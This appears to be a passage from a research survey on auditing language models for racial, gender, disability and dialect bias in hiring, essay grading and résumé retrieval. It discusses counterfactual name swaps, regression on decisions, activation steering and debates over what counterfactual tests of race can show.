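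In this example, two Black candidates, one strong and one weak, each compete against a white candidate with identical qualifications. We can approximate the advantage of a Black candidate with average qualifications by the overall advantage of 0.079. The strong candidate has skills one standard deviation above average and one more year of experience than average. The weak candidate is below average by the same amounts.

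| | Strong candidate | Weak candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage at average qualifications | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Adjustment for skills | +0.118 | −0.118 |
| Adjustment for experience | +0.009 | −0.009 |
| Total advantage over the white candidate | 0.206 | −0.048 |
| Chance of being chosen | 55% | 49% |

If a model reported that being Black adds 0.079 to a candidate's score, the report would be correct on average. But it would predict a 52% chance for both candidates, which understates the strong candidate's advantage and misses the weak candidate's slight disadvantage. That disadvantage could be zero, but the difference between the two candidates is much better supported, because the estimate for skills is about seven times its standard error.

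There are also two equally good ways to put this rule into words. Let *R* be 1 for a Black candidate and 0 for a white one, and let *S* be skill relative to the average. The relevant part of the score is

*aR* + *bS* + *cRS*

One can group this as (*a* + *cS*)*R* + *bS* and report that the advantage of being Black grows with skill, or as *aR* + (*b* + *cR*)*S* and report that Black candidates get more credit for skill. These descriptions sound like different policies, and a lawyer might react to them differently, but they predict exactly the same choices.

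The advantage for women was larger in better-paid occupations, and the penalty for disability was larger in occupations where more disabled people work.

### When information is missing

About a fifth of the candidates had no work experience. Their résumés had no section for past jobs and therefore no bullet points about general skills. Employers who lack such information sometimes judge an applicant by what they believe about the applicant's group, which economists call *statistical discrimination*.

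Missing experience hurt every candidate, but the penalty was 0.040 larger for women and 0.050 larger for disabled candidates. It reduced women's advantage from about 15% to 10% and raised the disability penalty from 7% to 11%. Wang and colleagues write that women, disabled candidates and Black candidates all received an extra penalty, but the estimate for Black candidates across all 20 post-trained models was only 0.019 and not statistically significant. In the ten matched pairs, however, post-training significantly increased the penalty for Black candidates by 0.054.

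The researchers leave open whether such inferences from group membership are accurate in the real labour market. The inferences could not be accurate in the experiment, because the researchers assigned every candidate's skills without regard to group.

A demographic feature can have an average weight near zero and still affect how a model judges other features. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* found this in Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored freelancers from 0 to 10. A female or Arabic-sounding name changed the average score by 0.002 points or less. But for men with Arabic names, the 2.25-point penalty for too little experience was 0.07 points smaller, and the 1.2-point penalty for having no reputation on the platform was 0.07 points larger. These differences are small, but an audit that compared only average scores would have missed them.

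Such interactions can matter for fairness without improving predictions much. Wang and colleagues report how well each regression predicts the models' choices on a scale where 0 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Letting qualifications count differently by group raised this figure only from 0.289 to 0.290. Adding terms for missing work experience raised it to 0.368. The simple regression had given the first year of experience the same weight as each later year, but the models apparently treated having no experience as a special case. Regression can describe a model's decision rule without relying on the model's own explanation, but the researcher still has to choose which kinds of rule the regression can express.

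### A study that found no gap

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates by race or gender. Its experiment differed from Wang and colleagues' in almost every respect.

| | Wang and colleagues | Fuentes and Mueller |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 29, with 3 to 235 billion parameters where known, plus commercial models such as GPT-5 | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B |
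| Decision | Choose one of two candidates | Answer yes or no about one candidate |
| Cue | Race, gender and disability stated outright | Name signalling race and gender |
| Jobs | 177 occupations | Information technology |
| Decisions per model | 70,800 | 444 |

Both studies asked models for a one-word or one-digit answer and analysed only the decisions. They can show whether a demographic cue such as race or gender influences those decisions, but they provide no evidence on whether models mention that influence.

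Fuentes and Mueller used 111 résumés, each under four names. Gemma-2-9B accepted 78.4% of both Black and white candidates, and in the other two models the rates differed by half a percentage point. The prompts were short and had no company details. Karvonen and Marks had also found almost no gap under those conditions.

With so few résumés, however, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the larger study's. If being Black raised the odds of acceptance by 8% in Gemma-2-9B, the acceptance rate would rise from 78% to about 79.3%, or one or two more résumés out of 111. If the names changed the decision in 5% of pairs, the researchers would have needed roughly 2,300 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Llama-3-8B accepted about 95% of candidates, which left even less room for a difference.

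Gao and colleagues also used names and yes-or-no decisions, but tested 24,024 pairs per model. Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the Llama model above, favoured Black candidates by 3.0 points. Three other models, which Wang and colleagues also tested, had gaps of 0.4 points or less, or no significant gap. Differences in model and sample size could therefore explain much of the disagreement.

Vohra and Ravikiran show how to make a null result more informative. They added artificial differences between groups to their ranking data and checked whether their analysis would find them. The analysis reliably recovered differences of 0.25 rank positions or more, but not differences of 0.05 or 0.10. Fuentes and Mueller did not run this kind of check on their hiring data, so their result rules out large gaps in three small models but provides little evidence about gaps of one or two points.

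The type of cue may also matter, and a stated attribute is not always the stronger one. Tamkin and colleagues had found smaller racial effects when only a name signalled race. But in Jev, the model that outputs probabilities, Ul Haq and colleagues found that Asian names lowered scores by 0.11 points compared with white names, while stating Asian ethnicity had almost no effect.

Choosing between candidates could produce larger effects than judging them one at a time. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Gemini relied more on demographics when it ranked freelancers side by side. But Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no difference between Black and white names when five current models ranked four candidates of varying quality (0.008 positions, interval −0.044 to 0.060). Separating these explanations would require running the same models on the same résumés and changing only the cue or only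 the format.

### Perceived competence inside the model

Fuentes and Mueller mainly studied whether a bias can remain inside a model when its outputs look fair. They computed an "expertise" direction from the difference in average activations between sentences by self-described experts and by beginners. They then had users ask work-related questions and state their race, gender or income. These details shifted the models' activations along that direction. The reading level of the answers varied with income, but varied little with race or gender despite the shift.

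The same direction affected hiring. Adding it to Gemma-2-2B's activations raised the acceptance rate from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%. But a model may not normally use a direction, even if adding or subtracting it changes the model's decisions. In Llama-3-8B, subtracting the direction cut the acceptance rate from 95% to 41%, yet without intervention, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones.

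The evidence for a hidden bias in hiring is weaker still. The main text states that internal signals differed between demographic groups in the hiring task, but an appendix reports no significant differences in the scores for those signals by race or gender. The evidence for hidden differences comes instead from the work-related questions, where the person was the user rather than a job applicant.

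Fuentes and Mueller also compared their models with the pre-trained versions. Post-training generally raised the expertise scores but left the order of the demographic groups mostly unchanged. This finding could be consistent with the large changes that Wang and colleagues attribute to post-training. A pre-trained model might already associate certain groups with competence but choose between candidates almost at random. Once post-training makes it base its choices on the résumés, those associations could start to affect who gets the job.

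## Grading essays, where the cue is part of the work

An auditor can change the name on a résumé without changing the candidate's qualifications, but dialect, fluency and tone are harder to separate from an essay's quality because they are part of the text the grader judges. Some teachers want these features to affect the grade, while others want only the argument to count. A model that lowers a score because of dialect may therefore be following the teacher's instructions or violating them.

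### Identical essays by different students

Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the essay the same and changing only the description of the student. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, to comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders as an English teacher would. The prompt either gave no information about the student or added a sentence saying, for instance, that the student was Black or an English language learner.

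The researchers also compared the words in the comments. When the prompt described an English learner, the models wrote more about spelling, verbs and tense and less about evidence and reasoning. When it described a Black student, they used "great" and "powerful" more often and "unclear" and "evidence" less often. For each description, Tan and colleagues picked the 20 most distinctive words and measured their share of the feedback, leaving out very common words and words about the essay topic. The share rose from 4.9% to 8.7% for English learners and from 1.0% to 2.9% for Black students. Because they chose the words from the same feedback, an increase was almost guaranteed, so only its size is informative.

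Some comments mentioned the cue openly, such as one that addressed the student and their peers "as young Black leaders", but others gave no sign of it. A reminder to capitalise "I" is accurate if the essay contains that mistake, but the essay also contained it when the model commented on the evidence instead, so the description of the student affected which accurate comments the model made. The Hechinger Report observed that such differences are hard to notice in a single piece of feedback but clear across hundreds of essays. Tan and colleagues did not count how often the comments mentioned the student's background, so their study shows the influence but not how often the models left it unstated.

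The prompt also specified feedback that would "best address the student's needs", which encourages a model to use any information it has about the student. Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects. The study also left out the newest models, as Education Week (2026) pointed out.

Evidence about scores for identical work is older. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 changed its scores for the same writing sample when the student's stated race, social class or type of school changed. In a related test on Punya Mishra's blog (2024), five models graded a passage that mentioned either classical music or rap. Every model gave the classical version a higher average score, but by at most 2.2 points out of 100. Claude Opus scored the two versions almost identically, but its feedback on the rap version was about one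 grade lower in reading level, a difference that an audit of scores alone would have missed.

### The same meaning in two dialects

Testing a cue inside the text requires two texts with the same meaning. Around 1960, the social psychologist Wallace Lambert and his colleagues developed a design for this called the *matched guise*. Listeners rated the character of recorded speakers without knowing that each speaker was bilingual and was heard twice, once in each language. Differences in the ratings therefore reflected attitudes to the languages rather than to the individual speakers.

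Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the design to language models. They used pairs of texts in African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own grammatical rules, and standard American English. "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room" would be such a pair. They then measured how likely the model was to use various adjectives for the writer. The association between an adjective and AAE is the average, over many pairs, of

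ln(*P*(adjective | AAE text) / *P*(adjective | standard text))

If a model gave "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after the AAE text and 0.2% after the standard one, that pair would contribute ln 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero would mean that dialect made no difference.

The results differed sharply from what the models wrote about Black people when asked directly. Gupta's *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect* reports that the direct question produced words like "brilliant" and "ambitious", while AAE text that didn't mention race produced "suspicious" and "ignorant". *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) adds that the gap was especially large in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. The researchers also ran imaginary trials in which, according to a summary posted by NALT Black Church, the models convicted 68.7% of AAE speakers and 62.1% of standard English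 speakers when the evidence differed only in dialect. Preliminary tests on Appalachian and Indian English found similar but weaker biases, so part of the effect may apply to nonstandard English in general.

The gap is evidence that the opinions a model states about a group are a poor guide to how it treats that group's dialect. It does not show that the models misdescribed their own decisions, because a favourable statement about Black people is not a self-report about how a model judges a text, and the main test asked for adjectives, not reasons.

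Later studies have mostly confirmed the effect of dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models scored tweets in African American English lower on positive traits and higher on negative ones, and that the bias grew when the models saw both versions of a tweet together. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), models' sentiment labels differed between dialects in 15 to 53% of text pairs. The favourable statements about African Americans have been less consistent. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), every model associated African Americans with unfavourable traits even when the prompt stated their race.

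### Keeping the argument and changing the wording

The same approach works for grading, at least in principle. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote model answers to 60 questions, a third of them essay questions. They then made three altered versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one with informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models, prompted not to penalise grammar, spelling, style or nonstandard English, graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows how many points the altered essays lost on average.

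| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Llama also penalised informal language very consistently. The reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, so nearly every informal essay lost close to two points. The models hardly penalised altered answers in maths and programming, but in maths they gave most answers nearly full marks, which could have hidden a small penalty.

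Each score came with a short justification, but Jadhav and colleagues did not analyse these, so the study shows that the cue influenced the scores but not whether the justifications left it out. They would be worth reading, because a justification that mentioned taking off points for slang would contradict the model's instructions. The experiment also used only 20 essays, and the paper reports no independent check that the altered versions kept the whole argument. A casual rewrite can easily lose a qualification or a link between two claims.

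*Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts* (Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues, 2025) instead used 5,875 real essays by students in grades 7 to 10. A program added spelling mistakes, Spanish words or a mixture of Spanish and English. The researchers then told GPT-4o to grade each essay from 0 to 100 on content alone and to ignore language errors. Outside the weakest quarter of essays, the changes lowered average scores. Spelling mistakes lowered them most, probably because they could affect any word.

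Among the weakest essays, the scores mainly became less predictable. With Spanish cognates (words such as "océano" for "ocean") in 40% of the possible places, one essay rose from 15 to 60 and another fell from 45 to 0. These are extreme cases, but they would cancel out in an average. The model was told to give only a number, so there was no rationale to check.

Even people can find it difficult to change the wording of an answer without changing its meaning. For *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues took 394 real answers to maths questions and replaced one feature of African American English (AAE) in each with standard English. One student had written "no one can't pay no more than 12$". In AAE, where several negatives can express a single negation, this means that nobody can pay more than $12. The standard version reads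 "any one can pay more than 12$", which means the opposite.

GPT-4o again gave only a number. On average, its scores for the original and standardised answers differed by 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 4, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.09. But most standardised answers still contained other nonstandard features, so this was a weak test of dialect as a whole. A prompt that included instructions not to penalise AAE raised scores by 0.34 points for the original answers and 0.26 for the standardised ones. Siedahmed and colleagues attribute the increase to those instructions, but the new prompt also dropped the requirement of a full explanation for the top mark, which could have raised scores by itself.

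### Fluent and confident research papers

The most thorough test of newer models used research papers, not student essays. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It rewrote each paper in four ways: with features of native or non-native academic English, and in a confident or a cautious tone. All four versions were grammatical. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reviewed them.

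None of the six models significantly preferred native to non-native writing. To check that the two versions differed enough for a preference to show, the researchers told three of the models to give substantial weight to style. GPT-5.5 then favoured the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, and the other two also clearly favoured it. The contrast with Jadhav and colleagues' results may be due to the newer models, the kind of writing, or both. The non-native essays in that study contained wrong articles and prepositions, so the graders may have penalised those errors rather than signs of a writer's first language.

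Confidence had a much stronger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious one higher for 6%. It would have accepted 21.0% of papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one. Its average score was close to the acceptance threshold of 4.5 out of 10, so small shifts often changed the decision. Gemma 3 scored the confident version higher for 52% of papers and the cautious one higher for 9%, but the decision changed in only 0.2% of cases because its scores averaged around 7.

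Most of this seems to be a penalty for caution. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. All six models scored the cautious versions lower than the originals, while only two scored the confident versions significantly higher.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also analysed which aspects of a paper the reviews praised or criticised. Reviews of the confident versions were more positive about presentation, but also about methodology, theory and contribution, although the research was the same. An author who read that the methodology was weak would not suspect that tone had influenced the review. This comes closer to showing an unverbalized influence than the grading studies above, but the researchers did not count how often reviews cited hedging or confidence as a reason.

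It is also debatable whether a reviewer should ignore hedging. "The method appears to improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "the method improves accuracy", even if the same data support both. On an automated check of factual consistency with the original, the cautious versions scored 0.895 and the confident ones 0.965. When the researchers removed hedging and boosting expressions before the comparison, the cautious score rose to 0.935. The hedges may therefore have changed the claims slightly, and a reviewer could reasonably respond to that change.

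### Human graders

Human graders are an imperfect standard because they may respond to the same cues. In *(Biased) Grading of Students' Performance*, which used a scale where lower is better, graders gave dictations an average grade of 3.09 when the student seemed to have a migrant background and 2.76 when the student did not. *A quasi-experimental study of ethnic and gender bias in university grading* (Bischoff, Ejrnæs and Rubin, 2021) tested for name-based bias using a Danish university's decision to stop showing examiners the students' names, and found no sign of it.

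Siedahmed and colleagues review earlier essay studies that provide the most direct comparison on dialect. In these studies, GPT-4 was slightly less biased against AAE than human graders, but it often misidentified the parts of speech it was correcting. Its feedback could therefore misdescribe the problem in a sentence even when dialect had affected the score.

Many studies use human scores to estimate essay quality. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) compared essays from the TOEFL English test that human raters had placed in the same band. An open model scored German speakers' essays 0.55 standard deviations above the average for their band, and Korean and Japanese speakers' essays 0.34 below. But there were only three bands, so the German speakers' essays could have been better than others in the same band. The human raters might also have been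 too generous to one group or too harsh on another.

*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found that, on some essay sets, GPT-4o's scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it identified them as non-native. It may have used the writer's background in scoring, but the same pattern could arise without any judgement about the writer, because an essay with many second-language features is both easier to recognise as non-native and more likely to lose points for those features.

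### What "clarity" is meant to measure

Suppose a rubric gives up to 10 points for clarity and a student writes:

> School should start at nine. The number 12 bus is usually late, so students who ride it miss the start of first period. They don't get any extra time to finish the work.

Another student makes the same argument in AAE:

> School should start at nine. The number 12 bus be late, so students who ride it miss the start of first period. They don't get no extra time to finish the work.

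In AAE, "be late" means that the bus is usually late. A model might give the standard version 8 points and the AAE version 6, and explain both scores with "I graded on clarity". Whether that explanation is good depends on what the teacher wants to measure.

| What the teacher means by clarity | Points the dialect should cost | Points it cost | "I graded on clarity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of standard written English | 2 | 2 | True |
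| Ease of reading for people who don't know AAE | 0.5 | 2 | Incomplete |
| Ease of following the argument for people who know both dialects | 0 | 2 | A cover for the cue |

If the course teaches standard written English, dialect is part of the criterion and the explanation is true, though "I took off two points for nonstandard grammar" would be more useful to the student. If the teacher cares about readers who don't know AAE, a group of such readers could rate both versions. If they found the standard version half a point clearer, clarity would explain only half a point of the two-point deduction. If the teacher only wants to know whether someone familiar with both dialects can follow the argument, the versions are equally clear and the word "clarity" hides the effect of dialect, even if the model doesn't intend to hide it.

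The model might also have misunderstood the AAE version. If it read "be late" as a typing error for "is late", it might take the sentence to be about one day and find the argument harder to follow. "I graded on clarity" would then accurately describe how it reached the score, but the score would partly measure the model's ignorance of AAE. The teacher could ask it whether the bus is late regularly or only today. If it answered correctly for both versions, a misunderstanding would be less likely to explain the two points.

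The other scores on the rubric can help too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that the scores a model gives in one response reflect a common impression of the essay, called a *halo*. Scoring each quality in a separate request halved the halo. If the AAE version also lost points for evidence, none of the three meanings of clarity would justify that loss, because both versions contain the same evidence.

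If the rubric doesn't define "clarity", no one could tell which meaning applies, even from a complete record of the model's scores. The teacher would have to decide what the word should cover.

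## Judging a stated rule when the true rule is unknown

With a planted rule, researchers can compare a model's description with the rule they wrote. In hiring, lending or grading, researchers have no such rule, so they have to check the description against other evidence about the model's decisions.

### Four substitutes for an answer key

The toy loan screener can show how the usual substitutes differ, because its rule is known. In the earlier case, 1,000 applicants had scores spread evenly from 40 to 79. Suppose half of them mention their congregation and gain the extra point. An auditor who didn't know the rule could look for this influence in four ways.

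One way to judge the stated rule is to use counterfactual pairs to measure the *average effect of changing the cue*, which is again 2.5 percentage points here. This directly tests a claim such as "religion made no difference". The auditor doesn't need a theory about the rest of the rule, but does have to think of the cue first.

*Regression weights* describe how several features trade off. If the auditor can see the scores, they can use regression to find that the congregation adds one point and each step in the credit rating adds four. Unlike the gap in approval rates, these weights don't depend on how many applicants are near the threshold, but they can mislead if the auditor fits the wrong form of equation.

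*Prediction of held-out decisions* can test almost any description. A tester applies the stated rule to new cases and counts how often it gives the model's answer. A rule that mentions only credit record, income, job and savings would be right for almost 99% of the applicants. It would fail only for the 12 or 13 in 1,000 who mention the congregation and would score 59 without it.

The fourth method, *removing an internal representation*, works only on a model whose activations researchers can change. Karvonen and Marks used it to remove a model's representation of race. If the decisions change after the removal, that is evidence that the model was using something along the removed direction, but the rest of the rule remains unknown.

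The four methods can therefore produce different results for the same self-report. If the screener reported that it used only the four financial features, the report would score close to the maximum on the prediction test, but changing the cue would show that the report was incomplete.

### Three descriptions of the same decisions

Prediction is a particularly weak test when features usually occur together. Suppose a different screener sees 100 equally qualified graduates and accepts half of them. Each application lists a name that most readers would associate with either a Black or a white person. It also lists a college that is either historically Black or mostly white, and that has a high or low national ranking.

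Three auditors propose three rules. The "race" rule accepts applicants with white-sounding names, the "college" rule accepts those from mostly white colleges, and the "prestige" rule accepts those from highly ranked colleges.

| Name | College | Ranking | Applicants | "Race" | "College" | "Prestige" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Mostly white | High | 48 | accept | accept | accept |
| Black | Historically Black | Low | 48 | reject | reject | reject |
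| White | Mostly white | Low | 1 | accept | accept | reject |
| White | Historically Black | Low | 1 | accept | reject | reject |
| Black | Mostly white | High | 1 | reject | accept | accept |
| Black | Historically Black | High | 1 | reject | reject | accept |
| White | Historically Black | High | 0 | accept | reject | accept |
| Black | Mostly white | Low | 0 | reject | accept | reject |

If the screener goes by prestige, the prestige rule predicts all 100 decisions, the college rule 98 and the race rule 96. The three rules give different predictions for only four applicants, and a language model that answers with some randomness could easily decide one or two of those differently next time.

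Regression has the same difficulty. The three features have pairwise correlations of 0.92 to 0.96, so in an ordinary linear regression the standard error for the college's weight would be five times as large as if the features were uncorrelated. The auditor would need about 25 times as many applicants to make up for this.

Writing new applications is much cheaper. Two kinds are enough to separate the three rules:

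- A Black-sounding name with a highly ranked, mostly white college. The race rule rejects this applicant and the other two accept.
- A white-sounding name with a low-ranked, mostly white college. The prestige rule rejects this applicant and the other two accept.

If the screener accepts both, the college rule is the only one of the three left. But the screener might be following a fourth rule, accepting anyone with at least two of the three favoured features. That rule gives the same answers as the college rule for both new applications and for all 100 original applicants. The two rules differ only in the bottom two rows of the table, which describe combinations that no applicant had. The auditor has to test all eight combinations, with several applications for each, to find out which rule the screener is following.

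Wang and colleagues avoided most of this problem by assigning demographics independently of qualifications, which Karvonen and Marks could not do with real colleges. Even all eight combinations can distinguish only between descriptions that someone has proposed. The screener might be responding to something else that is correlated with a high ranking, such as how often a college appears in the screener's training data.

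### Edits that should make no difference

Changing a name can also affect a result merely because some text has changed. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found this in four retrieval models, which employers can use to choose which résumés a person or another model will read. A retrieval model turns a job posting and each résumé into lists of numbers and ranks the résumés by their similarity to the posting.

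The researchers used 525 synthetic and 1,175 publicly available résumés with 154 job postings. For each posting they took the top-ranked résumés, changed the first name on each to signal a different race or gender, and counted how many fell out of the top group. They call this share *exclusion*:

exclusion = (top-*n* résumés that fall below rank *n* after the edit) / *n*

With *n* = 5, nearly half of the résumés dropped out. Averaged over groups of 5, 10 and 100, about 32% of the synthetic résumés dropped out for both race and gender.

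These numbers are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because Seshadri and colleagues found very similar exclusion rates when they swapped names within a group, such as one white woman's name for another that was about equally common. Replacing line breaks with spaces excluded 28% of résumés on average, and it removed 73% of the top five in one model, mistral-embed.

Exclusion counts every résumé that drops out, so a model that reacts to any edit will score high even if it treats all groups alike. To estimate the effect of race, an auditor must compare changes between groups with changes within a group. Comparing a change with its reverse also helps. Mistral-embed excluded 63% of the top five when male names became female and 28% when female names became male. General sensitivity to edits should affect both directions about equally, so this difference is better evidence of a gender effect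 than either figure alone. In the other three models, the difference was reversed.

The same caution applies to discordant pairs in yes-or-no decisions, because some are due to chance. Swapping names within a group would show how many decisions to expect to change with any new name. Chance distorts the net shift less, because random changes in both directions tend to cancel, though they still make it less precise.

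Control edits should also be about as large as the edit under test. When Seshadri and colleagues changed the name and also added extracurricular activities that signalled race, exclusion rose by 16 points for changes from white to Black and by 3 points for the reverse. A line about a student association adds more text than a new first name does, so a suitable control would add an activity of similar length that signals no particular group.

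### What else a name signals

An auditor cannot determine from control edits what the model infers from a name. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that names carry information about age, class and region as well as race and gender.

Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues measured this in people in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (2022). Across five surveys, 11,530 respondents gave their impressions of 1,000 full names. On average, they expected people with names common among Black and Hispanic Americans to have less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with names common among white Americans.

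One survey also told respondents the person's education. They still placed people with Black-sounding names in a lower social class, but the gap was much smaller when the person had an Ivy League degree. A hiring test could similarly check whether a name has less effect when the résumé gives strong evidence of a privileged background. If it does, class may explain part of the effect, but the result would not be conclusive because an elite degree also makes the candidate stronger.

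Some researchers doubt that this association undermines name experiments. In *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, Butler and Homola used public records and an audit with many aliases to test whether people respond to anything besides race. Crabtree and colleagues cite it among studies suggesting that signals of socioeconomic status do not influence how people respond. Both findings could be right, since people may associate a name with a class without acting on it. Neither finding shows how a language model responds to the same name.

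Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose treating race as a bundle of elements that researchers can study separately, instead of as one unchangeable trait. A post on Wasow's website, *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox* (2015), lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status among these elements. Some are easier to change than others, and their importance varies by place. Lecture slides by Wasow and Sen (2025), *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, cite research in which skin tone explained more economic variation than ethnic or racial category in Haiti, while category mattered more in Guatemala.

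Sen and Wasow describe two research designs that fit this view. One exposes decision-makers to a racial cue, as résumé experiments do, and the other compares members of the same group who differ in one element of the bundle. For a language model, the second design might keep a Black-sounding name fixed and vary the applicant's neighbourhood or dialect. Such a test would help explain why different cues for the same group produced different results in Tonneau and colleagues' study, because each cue may signal different elements.

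### Changing race and nothing else

The bundle raises a harder question about what a counterfactual pair tests. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) gives the usual counterfactual definition, under which an employer discriminates by race if it would have treated a candidate differently had only the candidate's race been different.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this definition misunderstands race. She starts from the view that racial categories come from history, including slavery, colonisation and segregation, rather than biology. If so, race affects what other facts about a person mean.

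Her example is a high-school diploma. Segregation and neglect have left large differences in average quality between schools in Black and white neighbourhoods, so an employer may read the same diploma differently on two résumés and see the candidates as differing in more than race. A researcher could give both candidates a diploma from a mostly white school or an integrated one, or add test scores, but each choice adds its own assumptions.

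If a researcher could remove all these differences, only the outward signs of race would remain, such as skin colour or a name. Kohler-Hausmann argues that a dislike of those signs alone would not explain why racial discrimination is a distinctive wrong. She considers discrimination a *thick ethical concept*, one that both describes an act and evaluates it. She still finds audit studies valuable. In her view, they provide evidence of discrimination because people judge that employers ought to treat the candidates alike, given what the racial categories are, and not because the studies isolate an effect of race.

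She also objects to the bundle-of-sticks metaphor because it suggests that researchers can change one element while the others keep their usual effects. An element may have its effect only because of the rest of the bundle. Wang and colleagues' results contain an interaction of this general kind, since the same skills counted for more on a Black man's résumé than on a white man's.

The best reply comes from Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*. He points out that a résumé experiment changes a signal of race rather than anyone's race, and that this can be informative even if race is a social construct.

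Weinberger uses Kohler-Hausmann's example of an imaginary society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement when a Royal approaches. She argues that an anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would miss the social order that gives capes their meaning. He agrees that lending a commoner a cape and stick would not explain why Royals have privileges. But it would show whether people on the pavement treat Royals and commoners differently.

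Weinberger analyzes whether a category *C* affects an outcome *Y* through a signal *S* of that category. The experimenter sets *S* to the value it would normally have if *C* were different, and leaves the qualifications unchanged. This works only if the signal tracks the category outside the experiment. In the 2004 résumé study that Weinberger discusses, Bertrand and Mullainathan surveyed people about candidate names and left out Maurice and Jerome because respondents did not perceive them as Black names, even though birth records showed they were disproportionately common among Black Americans.

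Greiner and Rubin had earlier proposed, in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), studying the decision-maker's perception of race instead of race itself. Weinberger objects that this requires details an experiment often doesn't need, about who perceived what and when. His version suits language models well, since an auditor can change a name without knowing whether or where the network forms anything like a perception of race.

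Weinberger concedes that the counterfactual test alone does not determine which comparison is right. Suppose an employer fires a man for being married to a man. If the employer would have kept a woman married to a man, the man's sex made the difference. If the employer would also have fired a woman married to a woman, sexual orientation seems the better description. Both counterfactuals can be true, and choosing between the comparisons requires a view about what the category of sex includes and why the law protects it.

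His reply works for the limited claim that auditors of language models most often need to make, that a signal of race changed the decisions. It does not show that race acted alone or that the change was unfair. If a model reports that it favoured an applicant's "disadvantaged background" and the auditor reports that the model favoured a Black-sounding name, a single name swap cannot show which description is better.

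### How many decisions a short rule predicts

Researchers can also ask how long a description has to be before it predicts most of a model's decisions. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, did this with small language models that they had fine-tuned for six yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting spam, toxic comments or sarcasm. Their method has four steps:

1. Translate the classifier's internal activations into words from its own vocabulary. Each word becomes a variable that is on or off for a given text.
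2. Select the words whose rates differ most between texts that the classifier labels yes and texts that it labels no.
3. Fit a rule that predicts the classifier's label from these variables. The rule can be a weighted sum or a few conditions joined by "and" and "or".
4. Test the rule on texts that played no part in the first three steps.

The table shows how often each type of rule agreed with the classifier, averaged over the six tasks.

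| Rule | Agreement with the classifier |
|---|---|
| Always give the more common label | 54% |
| One variable | 76.7% |
| Two variables | 81.1% |
| Up to five conditions joined by "and" and "or" | 86.0% |
| Sixteen weighted variables | 88.8% |

Using one variable closes about half the gap between the simplest guess and perfect prediction, and using sixteen closes about three quarters. Agreement varied greatly by task. With sixteen variables, it was 98.3% for spam but 75.0% for sarcasm.

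A sentence or two can state perhaps five conditions. In these experiments, rules of that length mispredicted one decision in seven, and rules with sixteen variables still mispredicted one in nine. The latter error rate is more than three times the average net shift that Arcuschin and colleagues found, so a rule could predict nearly 89% of a model's decisions and still omit an influence as large as that shift. The errors may come from many features with small effects, from combinations of features or from the method's choice of variables, so they are not in themselves evidence of a hidden bias. A different method might also find a better rule of the same length.

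The agreement scores are also weaker evidence about the classifiers' own rules than they seem. When Gao, Huang and colleagues kept the sixteen variables but fitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's decisions, agreement with the classifier was still 88.7%. The classifiers were usually right, so a rule for doing the task correctly predicted their decisions almost as well as a rule fitted to those decisions. On 281 texts that the classifiers got wrong, the rules fitted to their decisions matched them only 66.2% of the time. This resembles the common-sense confound in self-reports, and cases where a model departs from common sense are again a better test.

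A rule can even predict better with inaccurate inputs. The researchers trained a separate small network to guess the sixteen variables from the text and fed its guesses into the same rule. With one version of the network, the rule agreed with the classifier 93.3% of the time, although the network got all sixteen variables right for only 17.1% of texts. The wrong guesses tended to push the score towards the label the classifier had chosen.

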